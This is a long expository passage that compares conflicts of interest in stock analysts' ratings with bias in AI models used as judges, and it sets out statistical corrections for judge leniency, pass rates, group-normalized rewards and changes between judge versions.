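Removing authorship labels should make a judge's scores fairer but won't always lower them, because the labels can bias the judge in either direction and the author's style is still visible. Hiding a rating's consequences probably matters less, since mentioning them had only small average effects in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. Hiding an earlier verdict had the clearest benefit. GPT-4.1 corrected more of an older model's mistakes when it could not see that model's labels.

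To measure how much style affects ratings, an evaluator could have a third model rewrite every answer in the same style and then compare the scores. The rewriting might also change the quality of the answers, so people would have to check a sample.

### Choosing a judge from another family

Using a judge from a different developer removes the direct tie between the judge and the rated model, but it doesn't always lower the score. A model that marks down its own answers, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the test by Yang, Hu and colleagues, might get a higher score from an outside judge.

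A new judge also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the old one. Suppose a developer uses judge A to pick the best of 16 answers, and asks judge B to score the winner. If the two judges' errors are normally distributed with the same spread and unrelated to quality, then on average

> B's overrating of the winner = correlation between the judges' errors × A's overrating

In the earlier example, where quality and error both had a standard deviation of 1, A overrated the winner by 1.25 points. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B rates the winner correctly on average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, B overrates the winner by about 0.6 points. At a correlation of 0.9, B overrates it by about 1.1 points, so comparing B's score with A's would miss nearly all of A's overrating.

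Using a judge from another model family can remove a bias peculiar to the first family, such as scoring that family's phrasing higher. It doesn't remove a bias that both families share, such as rewarding length or a confident tone. The three models in Zhang's record of stock calls came from different developers but were usually right or wrong on the same calls. Judges of essays or chatbot answers may have less in common, but the fact that two judges come from different developers is weak evidence that their errors are independent.

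### Keeping developers away from the judge

The people who train a model do have a motive, and choosing the judge is an easy way to act on it. For example, Sunkavalli's twelve judges of Portuguese essays scored them, on average, 88 points below the human graders on a 1,000-point scale. If a developer tried three of these judges at random and kept the most generous, the average would be only 31 points below, a gain of 57 points with no change in the essays. Here the generous choice would usually also be closer to the human scores, so making it is not necessarily dishonest. But a reader who sees only the final score can't tell how much of it came from the choice of judge.

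The settlement kept bankers out of decisions about which companies analysts covered. A developer could similarly keep the training team from choosing the judge, its prompt, the test questions and the pass mark. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result would set all four before seeing any scores. The training team could still report errors in the answer key, just as a rated company can correct facts in a draft. An evaluator inside the company would still share the company's interest in a good result, as analysts do when their pay depends on the whole bank's profit. A fixed budget for outside evaluation, like the money the settlement set aside for independent research, would reduce that problem if payment didn't depend on the scores.

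The spread between judges shows what a developer could gain by choosing among them, but not how often developers do this. More direct evidence supports keeping the training judge out of the final evaluation. In the medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout*, a developer who had only the training judge's scores would have seen steady progress and missed the later decline.

The final evaluation may need separate criteria as well as a separate judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger models as judges, none of which had a part in training. Their ratings showed the decline in the medical answers only when they judged without the training criteria, which the policy had learned to satisfy.

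Even a separate judge loses some independence with repeated use. If developers test fifty versions of a model with it and release the one that scores highest, they are selecting partly for the judge's errors, even though they never trained the model on its scores. They could use one judge to compare versions and keep another, with fresh questions, for a single test of the chosen version.

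## Published rating distributions, quotas and relative ratings

Separating analysts from bankers targets the people who might want a high rating, but other remedies apply to the ratings themselves. Regulators can make a brokerage publish how many of its ratings are favorable, a brokerage can limit the share of its ratings in each category, and a rater can compare items with one another instead of scoring each against a fixed standard. These remedies can be used without knowing why the ratings are too high, so they are easier to apply to AI judges than rules about pay and supervision.

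### Printing the shares of buys, holds and sells

NASD Rule 2711, introduced in the US in 2002, required brokerages to print in their research reports what percentage of their ratings were buys, holds and sells. Investors could then see whether a firm rated only a few companies "buy" or three-quarters of its list. The rule also put pressure on the most generous firms to use other ratings more often.

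Brokerages still publish these figures. In UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers*, buys made up 52% of ratings in the first quarter of 2025 and neutrals 40%, which leaves about 8% for sells. The document also shows that 24% of the companies rated buy and 20% of those rated neutral had used the bank's investment banking services. That gap is small, and it may exist because companies with good prospects raise money more often. But outsiders can use these figures to look for favoritism toward clients without reading the research reports.

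*Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) examines how brokerages' percentages of buy, hold and sell ratings changed and how they related to the quality of the advice. The study covered 438,000 recommendations by 463 banks and brokerages on more than 12,000 companies, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). Buys fell from a peak of 74% of ratings to 42% at the end of June 2003, while sells rose from 2% to 17%.

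Nearly half of the three-year fall in buys came in the second half of 2002, as the disclosure requirement took effect. In those six months buys fell from 60% to 45% and sells rose from 5% to 14%. Lehavy thought the weak economy and falling market had probably contributed, but that the rule had also played an important role. The timing supports this, though it can't isolate the effect of publishing the percentages, because the same set of rules changed how firms paid and supervised analysts, and several large banks replaced their rating systems in the same months. Before these changes, brokerages outside the 2003 settlement had issued buys just as freely as the banks in it.

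The percentages also helped predict which ratings would make money. Buys from the brokerages with the smallest percentage of buys outperformed buys from those with the largest by an average of 50 basis points (half a percentage point) a month, or about six percentage points a year. Downgrades to hold or sell were more profitable to follow when they came from the brokerages with the largest percentage of buys, by 46 basis points a month.

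Either result could occur without differences in skill. Suppose two analysts correctly rank ten companies whose quality ranges from 1 to 10. One rates only the top three a buy, and the other the top seven.

| | Strict analyst | Generous analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Number of buys | 3 | 7 |
| Average quality of the buys | 9 | 7 |
| Average quality of the other companies | 4 | 2 |

Two analysts who know the same things about the companies can set different standards for a buy rating. The strict analyst's buys are better, and the generous analyst's other ratings are a stronger warning. The published percentages show roughly how strict each analyst is.

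A developer could easily publish the same information about an AI judge by stating what share of answers received each score. Readers would then know whether a 9 is rare or common. They still couldn't tell whether the judge was lenient, because the answers might deserve their scores.

### Sells issued to balance the percentages

A brokerage that has to publish its percentages of buy, hold and sell ratings also has a reason to manage them. Suppose a firm rates 20 companies, with 14 buys, 5 holds and 1 sell, so it reports 5% sells. If its analysts change two of the holds to sells, that figure rises to 15% without any change to the buys.

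Similarly, *Out of Balance* (Michaely, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found that after the reforms, analysts frequently issued a sell rating at the same time as a buy rating. They were more likely to do so when their mix of ratings had moved away from its historical pattern, and when they were more visible to the public. The paper found no such behavior before the settlement.

These paired sells were less informative than other sells. Share prices reacted less to them, and analysts were less likely to have cut their earnings forecasts for the same companies. Analysts probably chose some of these companies because they needed a sell. An analyst can reasonably recommend selling an overpriced share without expecting lower profits, but that is true of any sell, so it doesn't explain why forecast cuts were rarer for the paired ones. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues found that unfavorable ratings became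 less informative after the reforms, and sells issued because analysts needed one may be one reason.

An LLM judge that scores answers one at a time can't balance its ratings like this, because it has no access to its other scores, but a developer could. If customers distrusted a test in which 95% of answers passed, the developer could add some obviously bad answers. The pass rate would fall, but the judge would still pass the same doubtful answers. A published distribution is therefore much more useful if the developer also explains where the answers came from.

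### Quotas at HSBC and Merrill Lynch

Some brokerages went beyond disclosing their rating percentages and fixed or limited them in advance. In September 2001, HSBC told its analysts to publish as many negative ratings as positive ones and abolished "hold" ratings. Analysts were to recommend buying shares they expected to beat the industry average and selling those they expected to fall short of it (Langton, *Analyst recommendations now subject to review*, 2001). In effect, they had to rank the companies in each sector (IR Impact, *Putting a sell on hold*, 2001).

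HSBC was responding to criticism that banks' analysts praised companies to win their business. It also planned to invest its own money in its best research ideas, according to Business Today's *HSBC's equity analysis radically restructured* (2001), so a bad recommendation could lose money for the bank as well as its clients. Some critics still thought the changes did not go far enough, according to Professional Pensions' *HSBC fails to assuage critics*.

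Merrill Lynch at first relied on closer review. Before 2001, its committee of research directors and senior analysts checked ratings only when an analyst began covering a company or wanted to upgrade one. In 2001 the committee began checking every rating change and every material cut in an earnings estimate. This may have improved the research, but it also meant that analysts needed the committee's approval to downgrade a company.

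Under quotas that took effect in June 2008, Merrill's analysts could rate at most 70% of their companies "buy" and at most 30% "neutral", and had to rate at least 20% "underperform", according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill overhauls stock rating system*. Investment Executive reported that the limits applied separately to each "coverage cluster", a group of shares covered by one analyst or by several who shared an industry or region. Analysts therefore couldn't leave all the low ratings to colleagues in other industries.

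Merrill told its analysts in 2008 to rate at least 20% of stocks underperform, about four times the Wall Street average, according to Bloomberg's *Merrill Analysts to Rate 20% of Stocks `Underperform'* (2008). At the time, Merrill's analysts had sell ratings on about 12% of their companies, and Goldman Sachs had them on 15%. Candace Browning, Merrill's head of research, said that about 37% of stocks fall every year and that the limits would bring ratings closer to historical returns. The limits could also make buy ratings more useful. Business Today's *Goodbye good buys* (2008) observed that fund managers struggled to find the best buys when there were so many.

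The limit on neutral ratings prevented analysts from meeting the 70% limit on buys and the 20% minimum while rating most companies neutral. An analyst who thought only 40% of a cluster was worth buying had to rate at least 30% of it underperform.

Bank of America kept the three limits in Merrill's quota after it completed its purchase of the firm in January 2009. Its research reports printed them for years, with a note that the proportions might vary when a cluster's prospects called for it. HSBC's analysts, by contrast, no longer issue equal numbers of buys and sells. MarketBeat's *HSBC Analyst Recommendations & Stock Picks* lists 277 buys and 26 sells among 552 publicly reported ratings over twelve months, or more than ten buys for every sell. Most of the remaining 249 are presumably holds, the rating that HSBC had abolished.

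### What a quota costs

If 5 of 100 items are bad and a rater must mark at least 20 as bad, at least 15 sound items will get a bad mark, even if the rater knows exactly which five deserve it. A rater who finds only three of the five will wrongly mark at least 17. The smallest possible number of such errors is

> quota − number of bad items

when the quota is the larger of the two. If there are more bad items than the quota requires, a rater who ranks well can meet it without making any errors.

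Merrill's minimum of 20% underperform ratings was modest by Browning's figure. If 37 of every 100 shares fall, an analyst could meet the quota and still rate 17 of the falling shares neutral or buy. But the proportion of shares that fall varies greatly from year to year. Merrill's system began a few months before the crash of autumn 2008, when most shares fell, so 20% would have been far too low as a forecast of losses, though it could be too high in a strong year.

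A quota that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular group. Suppose one company in five is bad, the quota requires analysts to rate one in five as bad, and the bad companies are spread at random over clusters of ten. About 38% of the clusters will contain fewer than two bad companies, and their analysts will have to mark at least one sound company as bad. Rounding makes this worse in small clusters. Under a literal reading of Merrill's limits, an analyst with four companies could give at most two buys and one neutral, and so had to rate at least one company underperform.

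Merrill's definitions reduced this conflict. An analyst could rate a share "underperform" either because they expected it to lose money or because it was among the least attractive in its cluster, even if they expected it to gain. In a thriving industry, an analyst could therefore meet the quota without saying anything false. But an investor who saw only the word "underperform" couldn't tell whether the analyst expected a loss.

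A developer who uses a judge to discard the worst 20% of a model's answers has the same problem. If 5% of the answers are harmful and the judge ranks them perfectly, the filter discards all the harmful answers but also 15 of every 95 harmless ones, so its specificity is 84%. If a new version of the model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the filter still discards 20%, so the rejection rate doesn't show the improvement. Losing some good answers may not matter much when the developer is choosing training data and can easily generate more, but it matters more when each rejected answer leaves a user without help.

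A judge may not follow a quota stated in its prompt. GPT-5 mini put almost no chief executives in the lowest fifth, even when its instructions defined the scale in fifths. A program that sorts the scores can enforce the quota exactly, but only if the scores differ. If a third of the answers share the lowest score, the program has to choose arbitrarily among them to discard 20%.

### Analysts who rate on a curve

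Analysts partly compare companies with one another even when no rule requires it. In October 2013, one analyst rated Facebook a strong buy while another rated it a hold. The first covered five companies, including Netflix and Pandora, and Facebook had the highest expected return of the five based on that analyst's price targets. The second covered seven, including Apple and Google, and Facebook had the lowest expected return based on that analyst's targets. Bhattacharya, Shon and Zhang (2019) use this example in *Rating on a Curve* to ask whether a company's rating depends on which other companies its analyst covers.

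If all analysts rated entirely on a curve, the same company could be a strong buy for one and a sell for another. For example, five companies, A to E, might range from the most overvalued to the most undervalued. An analyst who covers A, B and C would rate C a strong buy because it is the best of the three. Another who covers C, D and E would rate C a sell. On an absolute standard, both should rate it a hold.

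The researchers collected ratings by 10,449 analysts of 7,570 companies from February 1999 to June 2017, for more than five million monthly observations. They measured each company's quality by the median price target of all analysts covering it, divided by its current share price. Their main test compared different analysts' ratings of the same company in the same month, so news about the company couldn't explain the differences. The test also accounted for each analyst's usual view of the company and for the bank's underwriting ties.

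On the five-grade scale, analysts rated a company 0.431 of a grade higher when it was the best in their group than when it was the worst. For the very best and worst companies overall, the difference was only 0.216 of a grade. The smaller difference fits the explanation that analysts compare companies within their group, because an outstanding company looks good in almost any group. Grading purely on a curve could move company C by four grades, far more than either difference, so most of a rating still reflects an absolute opinion.

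Of the 69 analysts whose published rating definitions the researchers could classify, only four rated shares relative to the others they covered. The definitions of 23 used expected return alone, while 27 compared it with the market and 15 compared it with the industry.

Investors can earn less by ignoring the comparison group. Buying all the strong buys and betting against all the holds and sells would have returned 0.39% a month. Buying only the strong buys of analysts with the best groups, and betting against only the holds and sells of analysts with the worst groups, would have returned 0.74%. The lowest-rated shares in the best groups returned 0.88% a month, more than the 0.64% for strong buys in the worst groups.

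The study based its measure of a group's quality on analysts' price targets, so it doesn't compare ratings with a standard independent of analysts. But the returns are independent, and they suggest that rating on a curve loses useful information about the group as a whole. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw a similar loss when they subtracted each prompt's average from reward models' scores.

Rating partly on a curve hasn't stopped analysts from being lenient either. It raises some companies' ratings and lowers others', but the average can stay close to "buy". A forced distribution would control the average, but it would also introduce the errors described above.

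### Comparing AI answers with one another

An evaluator can convert a judge's existing scores into percentiles, which give each answer's position in a batch. Suppose one judge gives five answers 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and another gives them 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Both sets of scores produce the same percentiles, so the conversion removes the first judge's extra five points. It also removes compression, as long as the judge gives different scores to answers of different quality. But the third and fourth answers stay tied, because the conversion adds no information about them.

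Asking the judge to compare the answers directly, in pairs or in a larger batch, adds information. In Landesberg's test, direct comparison removed nearly all of GPT-5's ties.

In direct comparisons, a judge may choose an answer because of its position. Running each pair in both orders guards against this but doubles the number of judgments. Counting a changed verdict as a tie also brings back some of the ties that direct comparison was meant to remove.

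Comparing answers directly can also let a tiny bias decide the result. Suppose a judge's impressions of two equally good answers are 8.1 and 7.9, and the difference comes only from the first answer's neat bullet points. If the judge scores each answer alone in whole numbers, both get an 8 and the bias has no effect. But if it must choose between them, the answer with bullet points wins every time, whichever is shown first. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured self-preference using pairs of answers that were about equally good. Allowing ties helps only if the judge declares one when the difference is too small to matter.

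Pairwise verdicts, unlike single scores, can contradict one another in a loop. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. The evaluator then has to fit a ranking that agrees with as many verdicts as possible, and the final ranking won't show how often the judge contradicted itself.

Ranking a whole batch in one prompt avoids these loops and takes far fewer prompts. But if the judge also gives grades, batching doesn't reliably correct the level of the scores, as Rilke and Sliwka's mixed results with batches of five showed. The judge can compare the items with each other, but the batch contains no information about what a 3 or a 5 should mean.

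Win rates also depend on the opponent, just as stock ratings on a curve depend on the comparison group. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model wins 88% of comparisons against an opponent whose answers score two points below its own, but only 27% against one whose answers score one point above. A developer can therefore report a high win rate by choosing a weak opponent, even if the judge is fair, so readers need to know which opponent was used.

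### Rewards normalized within a group

Many current training methods make rewards relative with a simple calculation. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the policy writes several answers to one prompt and a scorer rates each of them. The training program then calculates

> normalized reward = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

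Training makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely. The table gives the results for five groups of four answers.

| Scores | Normalized rewards |
|---|---|
| 9, 9, 8, 9 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| 3, 3, 2, 3 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| 9, 9, 1, 9 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| 1, 1, 2, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

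For the first group, the average is 8.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each 9 is 0.25 above the average, so its normalized reward is 0.25 / 0.433, or 0.58. The second group's scores are six points lower but give the same normalized rewards, so a judge's leniency has no effect on training if it raises every score by the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward likewise makes no difference when a reward model is trained on comparisons. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes linear compression. For example, scores of 9, 5, 5 and 1 give the same normalized rewards as 6, 5, 5 and 4.

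But the division also removes real differences in how far answers fall from their group's average. The third answer in the third group scored 1, perhaps because it was dangerous, but training discourages it no more than the answer that scored 8 in the first group. If that 8 was a random error by the judge, training pushes the policy away from a good answer as strongly as from the one that scored 1. Some developers therefore subtract the average but skip the division. The answer that scored 1 then gets −6 and the one that scored 8 gets −0.75, but a judge that compresses its scores will again weaken the rewards.

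In the fourth group, all the answers are bad, but training makes the least bad one more likely. That can be useful early on, when a policy has no better answers to learn from, but it means that a positive reward isn't evidence of an acceptable answer. As with a quota, some answers must also receive a negative reward whenever the scores differ, even if all of them are excellent.

The policy learns nothing from the fifth group. The formula would divide zero by zero, so programs usually add a tiny number to the denominator, which makes every reward zero. Developers can discard such groups and use other prompts, but they still won't know which of the four answers was best.

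Leniency can still distort normalized rewards when it raises scores to the top of the scale. Suppose four answers deserve 10, 9, 8 and 6, and a judge adds two points to each, up to a maximum of 10. Its scores are 10, 10, 10 and 8. The answer worth 8 is below the group's true average of 8.25, so accurate scores would give it a normalized reward of −0.17. The lenient judge's scores give it +0.58, the same reward as the best answer.

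Normalization also doesn't remove leniency toward only some of the answers, because subtracting the group average removes only the part of the judge's error that all the answers share. If four answers all deserve a 7 but the judge adds two points to the two longest, their scores are 9, 9, 7 and 7. The normalized rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

Developers also can't use normalized rewards to see whether training is working, because the rewards within each group always average zero, whether the policy is new or fully trained. To measure progress, developers have to look at the original scores, which still reflect the judge's leniency, or run a separate evaluation.

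A fixed reference answer can give comparisons an absolute standard. People agree on a barely acceptable answer to a prompt, and the judge compares each new answer with it. If the judge prefers the reference to every answer in a group of four, none of them should pass, even though normalizing scores within the group would give at least one a positive reward unless all four scores were equal. The reference must stay the same across versions of the model, and the evaluator still has to check that the judge isn't choosing by position or style.

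## Calibration audits and discounts applied by the reader

Readers who know that a rater is generous can lower the ratings themselves. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) found that large investors did this with analysts' ratings but small investors didn't. An evaluator can correct an AI judge's ratings in a similar way, but has to measure the judge's errors first, because the judge may be harsh instead of generous.

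### How large and small investors read a "buy"

The trading records didn't name the investors, so the researchers went by the size of each trade. They treated trades below $20,000 as those of small investors and trades above $50,000 as those of large ones, and left out the trades in between. For each trade they worked out whether the buyer or the seller had wanted it done immediately. They then calculated, for each company and day,

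> imbalance = (trades started by buyers − trades started by sellers) / all such trades

and compared the figure for the two trading days around a new rating with the company's usual figure that year. The table shows how investors reacted to analysts whose bank had no underwriting tie to the company.

| New rating | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
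| Buy | No significant reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No significant reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large investors behaved as if each favorable or neutral rating were one grade lower. They reacted even less favorably to buys and strong buys from affiliated analysts. Small investors took the ratings literally and bought just as eagerly when the analyst was affiliated.

Taking analysts' ratings literally was expensive. An investor who bought on every "buy" or "strong buy" and sold on every "sell" or "strong sell" would have ended the year 17.8% below a forecast based on the shares' earlier performance by following affiliated analysts, and 4.5% below it by following others. These figures probably exaggerate the losses, because analysts often recommend shares that have just done well, which raises the forecast. In a simpler comparison, limited to companies that had recently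 sold shares, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5% in a year and following other analysts returned 13.8%, while buying all the companies returned 15.8%.

Reading the ratings more strictly removed much of the shortfall but still didn't produce a profit. An investor who bought only the strong buys and sold everything else would have ended up 3.9% short following affiliated analysts and 2.5% short following the others. Discounting the ratings corrects their level, but it can't add information the analysts didn't have.

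Even if small investors didn't know which analysts were affiliated, they should have discounted all analysts if they knew that some were biased, but they discounted none. They could also have favored brokerages that never underwrite shares, which made up 105 of the 382 in the sample. *Are small investors naïve?* (2003), a preliminary draft of the study, found that they reacted less strongly to these brokerages' buy recommendations than to others until the analyst scandals of 2001 and 2002, and more strongly afterwards. Information about the conflicts of interest had been available for years, so its availability alone seems to have had little effect.

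Large investors may not have been discounting the ratings. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites research in which analysts also gave useful information to some fund managers through social networks. If an analyst published a "hold" and privately advised a fund to sell, the fund would have sold whether or not it distrusted the rating, so the trading records can't distinguish discounting from private advice.

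A program that accepts every answer scoring 7 or more takes the scores at face value, as small investors did with analysts' ratings, so someone has to build the discount into the program. AI judges err in both directions, so the particular judge has to be tested to determine how much to correct its scores and whether to lower or raise them.

### Correcting a pass rate

The usual test is an anchor set, a fixed sample of work with trusted human scores. For a judge that only passes or fails answers, the evaluator uses the anchor set to measure its sensitivity (on good answers) and its specificity (on bad ones). Rearranging the earlier equation for the reported pass rate then gives

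> true pass rate = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians have used this correction for imperfect screening tests since 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, close to the limits that *Beyond Consensus*, the study from the National University of Singapore, gives for most of its judges. If the judge passes 87.6% of a model's answers, the true pass rate is

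> (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 60%

An AI judge might pass 87.6% of one model's answers and 91.8% of a better model's when the true rates are 60% and 80%. The 20-point difference between the models then looks like 4.2 points before correction.

Dividing by 0.21 multiplies both that difference and any chance error by about 4.8. With 1,000 answers, the reported 87.6% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way at the 95% confidence level, so the corrected 60% has a margin of nearly 10 points.

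The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, and their errors widen the margin further. Lee and colleagues therefore combine all three sources of uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

> [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the reported pass rate on *n* answers and *t* is the corrected rate. The judge's specificity, *q₀*, is estimated from *m₀* bad anchors, and its sensitivity, *q₁*, from *m₁* good ones. With 100 anchors of each kind, the margin in the example grows to about 22 points either way.

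The evaluator could have estimated the model's pass rate directly from human labels on 200 randomly chosen answers, with a margin of error of about 7 points. For this judge, the evaluator would do better to use those labels alone. A corrected judge can give a smaller margin only if it makes few errors. When its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even if the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers and half of the answers are good. At 90%, the corrected judge has the smaller margin as long as the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

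Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, treating the human votes as correct. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another collection of chatbot comparisons, so whether a judge is accurate enough also depends on the task.

The method's error margins appear reliable. In a test on six chatbots, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as anchors, the 95% ranges contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the ranges were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to tell two similar models apart.

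An evaluator can narrow the range a little by choosing which answers to label. In the example above, about two-thirds of the uncertainty from the anchors comes from the bad ones, so labeling extra bad answers helps more than labeling extra good ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each first and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels.

### When the share of good answers changes

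A simpler correction subtracts the judge's average error on the anchor set, but it is inaccurate when the new answers are better or worse than the anchors. If 60% of the anchors are good, the judge in the example overstates the pass rate by 27.6 points. An evaluator who subtracts 27.6 points from the better model's 91.8% gets 64.2%, but the true rate is 80%. The subtraction is too large because the better model produced fewer bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake.

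The formula with sensitivity and specificity gives the right answer for both models because it allows for this change. It does require the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, which may not hold if a new model's bad answers are harder to recognize. An evaluator who suspects that length affects the judge can measure sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers, correct each group's result, and combine them, as Lee and colleagues propose. Each group then needs enough anchors.

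### Why a majority of lenient judges stays lenient

Adding judges may cost less than collecting human labels, but a majority vote can catch fewer bad answers than a single judge. Suppose 14 judges each notice a bad answer 25% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would reject only about 4% of bad answers, because at least seven judges would have to notice the same fault. If four objections were enough to reject an answer, the panel would catch about 48%. If each judge also wrongly rejected 4% of good answers, the four-objection rule would reject only about 0.2% of them.

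*Beyond Consensus* tests a minority veto, which rejects feedback when at least four judges call it invalid. Fourteen models wrote feedback on students' programs, and all fourteen then judged it. People labeled the feedback from six of the models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of it valid. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The veto caught 30.9% and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

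The veto caught less invalid feedback than expected from independent judges because the judges often missed the same faults. All the judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, compared with about 2% if their errors had been independent. No voting rule can reject feedback that every judge accepts. *CARE* (2026) also warns that the biases of pooled judges can compound in ways that corrections for individual judges don't capture.

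The veto estimated the models' overall pass rates well. Its largest error for any of the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge and 14.8 for the majority vote. But most of the majority vote's error arose because about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or in the wrong format, and the majority rule in effect counted them as objections. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points.

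The veto's accuracy also depends on how much of the feedback is bad. At the rates above, the panel still accepts 69% of invalid feedback. When 92.5% of the feedback is valid, the valid feedback it wrongly rejects nearly offsets this error, and the pass rate is 93.5%. For a model whose feedback was valid only 60% of the time, a panel with the same error rates would produce a pass rate of about 85%. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number of objections, so the veto still requires an anchor set.

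They got closer by estimating every judge's sensitivity and specificity together with every model's true pass rate. Fourteen judges and fourteen models give 196 reported pass rates, and the method looks for the 42 unknown values that best fit them. Without human labels it failed, with an error of 15.8 points, because a lenient panel grading weak work can report the same rates as an accurate panel grading good work. Labeling all of one model's outputs was enough to match the veto, and labeling five models' outputs reduced the error to 1.2 points. The 1.2-point figure is an average over six tests with one unlabeled model each, so it isn't directly comparable with the veto's largest error across six models. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the research group's own summary, labeling the five sets took about 200 hours.

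### Recalibrating numerical scores

For a judge that gives numerical scores, the simplest correction adds or subtracts its average gap from the human scores. This works for a judge that is two points too generous throughout the scale. If the judge also compresses the scale, the evaluator can fit a straight line to the anchors:

> corrected score = c + k × judge's score

Judge D in the earlier table scored 2.5 + 0.5 × quality. Doubling its scores and subtracting 5 turns 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 into the correct 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. This method can't correct Judge B's scores, because any rule that uses only the score will change its two 8s to the same number. Separating them requires new information, such as the judge's internal probabilities or a direct comparison.

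A monotone correction replaces the straight line with a curve that never reverses the order of two scores. It suits a judge that scores accurately in the middle of the scale but too high at the bottom. One common version matches percentiles, so the judge's median score becomes the human median, its 90th-percentile score becomes the human 90th percentile, and so on.

Sunkavalli tried these corrections on the twelve judges of Portuguese essays. Each of 200 random trials used some essays as anchors and 400 others to test the corrections. The table gives the judges' average error (the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily) on the 1,000-point scale.

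| Correction | Anchor essays | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average gap | 10 | 167 |
| Average gap | 30 | 162 |
| Average gap | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Matched percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Correcting for only the average gap achieved about 78% of the largest reduction by any method with thirty anchors, and 84% with a hundred. Fitting a straight line did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

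The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so a grader who gave every essay the human average would have had an error of about 180. The uncorrected judges had larger errors than that, and the best correction had an error only 14% smaller. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about which essays were good, which changing the scale can't remove. Scoring each essay several times doesn't remove it either, since Sunkavalli found that repetition made a judge's scores steadier but not as accurate as a second trained grader's.

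Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for matched percentiles to overfitting, meaning that the curve followed accidents in the anchor essays. There is another explanation, which doesn't depend on the number of anchors. Matching percentiles gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores, and so stretches the judge's errors too. If *r* is the correlation between the judge's and the human scores, the expected errors are

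> same spread as the human scores: standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − r))
>
> best-fitting straight line: standard deviation × √(1 − r²)

With a standard deviation of 180 and a typical correlation of 0.52, the errors come to 176 for matched percentiles and 154 for the straight line, almost exactly what Sunkavalli measured. The straight line has the smaller error because it pulls uncertain scores toward the average. This compresses the scale, so an evaluator who needs to find the very best or worst essays may prefer matched percentiles despite their larger error.

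### The effect on who passes

Correcting for a judge's overall harshness or leniency matters most when a pass mark decides whether an essay passes. Nova Lite was the harshest of the cheap judges of the Portuguese essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays were ones that it failed but the human scores would have passed. It wrongly passed only 1%.

After Sunkavalli corrected the average gap with 100 anchors, Nova Lite's total mistakes fell from 57% of the essays to 26%. Wrongful fails fell to 10%, but wrongful passes rose to 16%. The correction removed Nova Lite's severity but not its poor ranking of the essays, so the remaining mistakes went in both directions. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should make pass-or-fail decisions about students unassisted, even after correction.

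The human scores for these essays are uncertain, so Sunkavalli also checked uncorrected judges on English essays that two trained people had graded. Measured against the second grader's scores, the judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all the essays, depending on the judge, and the typical figure was 66%. The first grader wrongly failed 4%.

### Noticing that the judge has changed

A correction applies to one version of a judge. Companies can replace or withdraw the models they offer over the internet, and a new version may score differently. If a school graded essays like Sunkavalli's and switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its scores would have fallen by about 133 points even if its students wrote just as well. Measuring each version's gap on the same 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, and left an error of less than 13 points in 95% of trials.

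An evaluator can detect such changes with fewer essays and no new human labels. Sunkavalli had both versions score the same essays and tested whether the average difference in scores was larger than chance would produce. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a drop of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

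The number of essays needed depends on how much the difference between versions varies from essay to essay. If its standard deviation is 47 points, the lowest in the audit, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10.5 points, which is too large to detect a 19-point change reliably. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points. An evaluator should therefore decide the smallest change that would affect anyone's result before choosing the number of essays.

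Tracking the judge's agreement with human scores works less well. With 20 essays, it detected the large Claude Sonnet change only 77% of the time, and a fall in agreement doesn't show whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient.

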